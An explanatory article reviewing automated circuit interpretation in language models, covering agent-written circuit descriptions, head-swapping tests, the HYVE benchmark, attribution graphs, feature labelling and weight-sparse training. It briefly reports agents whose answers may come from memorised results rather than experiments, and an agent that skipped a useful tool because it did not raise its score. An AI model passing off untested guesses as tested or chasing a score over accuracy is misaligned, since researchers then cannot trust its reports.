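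The researchers compared the agent's descriptions with six published analyses: IOI in two models, greater-than, entity tracking, three-letter acronyms, and questions about the colours of objects. The IOI circuit for GPT-2 small left out eight of the original 26 heads, the backup name movers, whose roles are among the hardest to establish. A second model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one from the published list. This test is lenient because a vague description can still be closer to the right answer than to the others, and the greater-than analysis has only two groups to choose from.

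Over three runs of every analysis, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Its descriptions often, but not consistently, matched the published ones. It also did no better overall than a one-shot baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote a description straight away. Letting the agent design experiments therefore brought no measurable gain, although testing an explanation on new prompts didn't count towards the score.

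### Answers the model already knew

Both Claude and the judge, GPT-5, could recall much of the IOI circuit, so agreement with the published analysis is weak evidence that the agent worked out the roles. The problem was hard to notice because the agent never said it recognised the task and seldom used the published terms. Its answers also contained errors despite what the model knew.

Guessing can produce similar results. Claude said it didn't know the entity tracking circuit, but when the researchers asked how such a circuit would work, it described an algorithm much like the published one.

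To find out how much the experiments mattered, the researchers corrupted the results that the model received:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

On the IOI task, both systems' scores fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so neither relied on memory alone. Below 0.7, the scores hardly changed, possibly because the real pattern was still visible through the noise or because the model filled the gaps from memory.

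### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend, and separately those that determine what they write. The distance between the heads is the average change in the predictions:

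distance = ½ (√JSD attention + √JSD writing)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If a is a head's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

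A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head would fit better in another group. The table gives the average scores.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
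| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems did better than chance, but their groups were usually less coherent than the published ones. Results also varied between runs. The best run on acronyms scored 0.30, well above the published groups, so the test could help a researcher choose among several runs.

Two heads that hardly affect the prediction will seem interchangeable in this test even if they do different things, and so may heads whose loss the model can make up for. The score evaluates only the grouping, so a coherent group can still have the wrong name. The researchers describe the method as a proof of concept.

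### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. Khan, Kohli and colleagues did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* with 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The circuits contain 163 components in total, and each circuit's program determines what its components do.

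The agent HYVE observes a component, states a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the model. If the test fails, HYVE tries again, up to three times. It then gives each component one of five general labels, writes a description, and infers the task from the whole circuit. Two language models graded the descriptions and task statements, and the lower grade counted. All scores run from 0 to 1.

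| Model running HYVE | Correct label | Quality of description | Correct task | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The labels are easier to get right than they look, because an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are closer to what a researcher needs, and even the best model's descriptions scored only slightly above "partially correct" on average.

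The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker. Better tools could fix many of the coding errors, but not tests that fail to check the claim.

When Khan, Kohli and colleagues removed the testing stage, the descriptions' quality scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.07. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description can therefore come from a plausible guess, and a researcher who sees only the description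 can't tell whether it was tested.

The circuits are also very small, averaging two components. To test the agents on a larger model, the researchers took a published ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They worked out each component's role by hand as a reference, and three people graded the agents' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got seven wrong. It often treated a component whose output resembled the answer as a cause of the answer. A high score on circuits with known answers therefore poorly predicts how an agent will do on an ordinary model.

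### Attribution graphs

The agents above explain whole heads and MLP blocks, which often do several things at once. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that uses smaller units and needs no counterfactual prompt. They build a replacement model by training a network called a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the MLP blocks. Like the network in Goodfire's greater-than study, the transcoder reproduces the blocks' output with sparsely active features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as text about Texas.

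The researchers run one prompt and hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from that run. Features then affect one another through multiplication and addition. If a feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 connects it to a later feature, it contributes 1 to that feature's input. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* calculates these effects for every active feature, input token and output logit, and for error nodes, which represent what the transcoder did not reproduce. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt.

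The method doesn't need a template because it traces what contributed to one prediction, not what differs between two. Like other methods without counterfactuals, it therefore mixes features that make the next word a name with features that determine which name. Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the mechanism. For example, a graph of the IOI circuit would not show how the S-Inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention.

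A full graph is too large to read, so people prune it, group features that seem to have the same meaning, and name the groups. For a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a researcher might name one group of features "Texas". The researcher can then test the name by replacing those features with ones for California and checking whether the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento.

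Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding a graph took a person a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. Its researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other models, describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps behind an output. Each graph covers a single prompt, so explaining a general behaviour requires choosing more prompts and comparing their graphs.

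### Automating the names of features

Later work has automated some of the grouping. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tests features on prompts that each vary one concept, and groups the features that respond in similar ways. On two circuits for recalling capitals, the groups had an average replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the answer that passes through the chosen features rather than through errors, so the explanation left out nearly half of that influence. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that the graph accounts for. Attribution graphs remove the need for a prompt template when searching for a circuit, but this method still needs someone to design prompts for labelling the features.

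Individual features also need descriptions. The usual automatic method is to give a language model text on which the feature is active and ask it to describe the feature. A test then measures how well a model can use the description to predict where the feature will be active. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, checked 50 descriptions produced this way by Delphi, a standard library, and judged that 19 failed. Some were too broad or too narrow. Others described the preceding text, although the feature mainly affected which word came next.

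Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent to fix these problems, but it scored 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Descriptions by human experts scored only 67.6%, apparently because the test penalises careful wording. For one feature, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on the part of the test that uses whole sentences. The human description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. The sample is small, and Parkhamchuk and Payne themselves defined what counts as a good description, but the result suggests that an agent trained or prompted to raise such scores could produce worse explanations. Their agent had a tool for measuring a feature's effect on the output but rarely used it, because doing so didn't improve the score.

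Even an accurate label can suggest a false explanation of what a feature does. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that were more active when GPT-2 small failed an IOI prompt. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts but only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature changed accuracy on the 45 prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the model didn't fail because a feature for encryption disrupted its choice of name, or at least not because of that feature by itself. The model may not have chosen the wrong name at all, since the test counted any word other than the right name as a failure, and "gave the keys to" can easily continue with "the".

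### Training models with readable circuits

The methods so far try to explain a model after training. Researchers can also train a model to be easier to explain, and Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training as one way to do this. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron takes input from hundreds of numbers and sends output to hundreds more, so even a short list of neurons has too many connections to follow. Weight-sparse training forces most of the connection weights to zero.

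In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code, then pruned each model to the parts it needed for one simple task. In the circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can check this account by reading the connections, whereas a label for a head in GPT-2 small summarises how the head behaved on a set of prompts.

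Sparse models are easier to read, but they need far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. The approach also requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain the models people already use. The researchers still had to write the tasks and interpret the neurons, although a circuit with so few parts takes much less time to interpret. The tests on different templates also showed that a sparse model doesn't necessarily use one circuit for the whole task.

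### What people still inspect

Search programs have replaced most of the inspection that Wang and colleagues used to decide what to patch next. *MechRL* (2026) goes further by training one program to remove unneeded edges across twelve behaviours, and reports that the program also finds circuits for behaviours it wasn't trained on. Its output is still a set of edges. HYVE starts from a finished circuit, which MechRL could supply, but a person would still have to choose the behaviour.

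The choice of prompts affects the explanation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a task is a human concept, which researchers define only through a set of prompts. The usual search then returns one circuit for the whole set. If the model handles some of the prompts by a different mechanism, that circuit will mix mechanisms, and an agent asked to explain it may still give it a convincing name.

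Agents have made it cheap to draft names. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. But every study described here relied on people to check the names. People annotated the 163 components in HYVE's benchmark, established the reference roles in Llama-3-8B, and read Delphi's descriptions one by one. People's role has therefore shifted from producing explanations to checking them. Researchers can still save a lot of work by checking only a sample, provided the agent's errors on the sample are typical of the rest. Gemini's results on Llama-3-8B are a reason not to assume this.

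Some of the checking could be automated too. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes having a second agent rerun the first one's experiments, and using new scenarios to test whether a finding generalises. Rerunning an experiment would catch coding errors and invented results, but not a badly designed test. New scenarios are more demanding, because an explanation has to predict what the model will do in them. The DoubleIO prompts, for example, exposed a flaw in the accepted account of the IOI task, but only because someone had thought to repeat both names.
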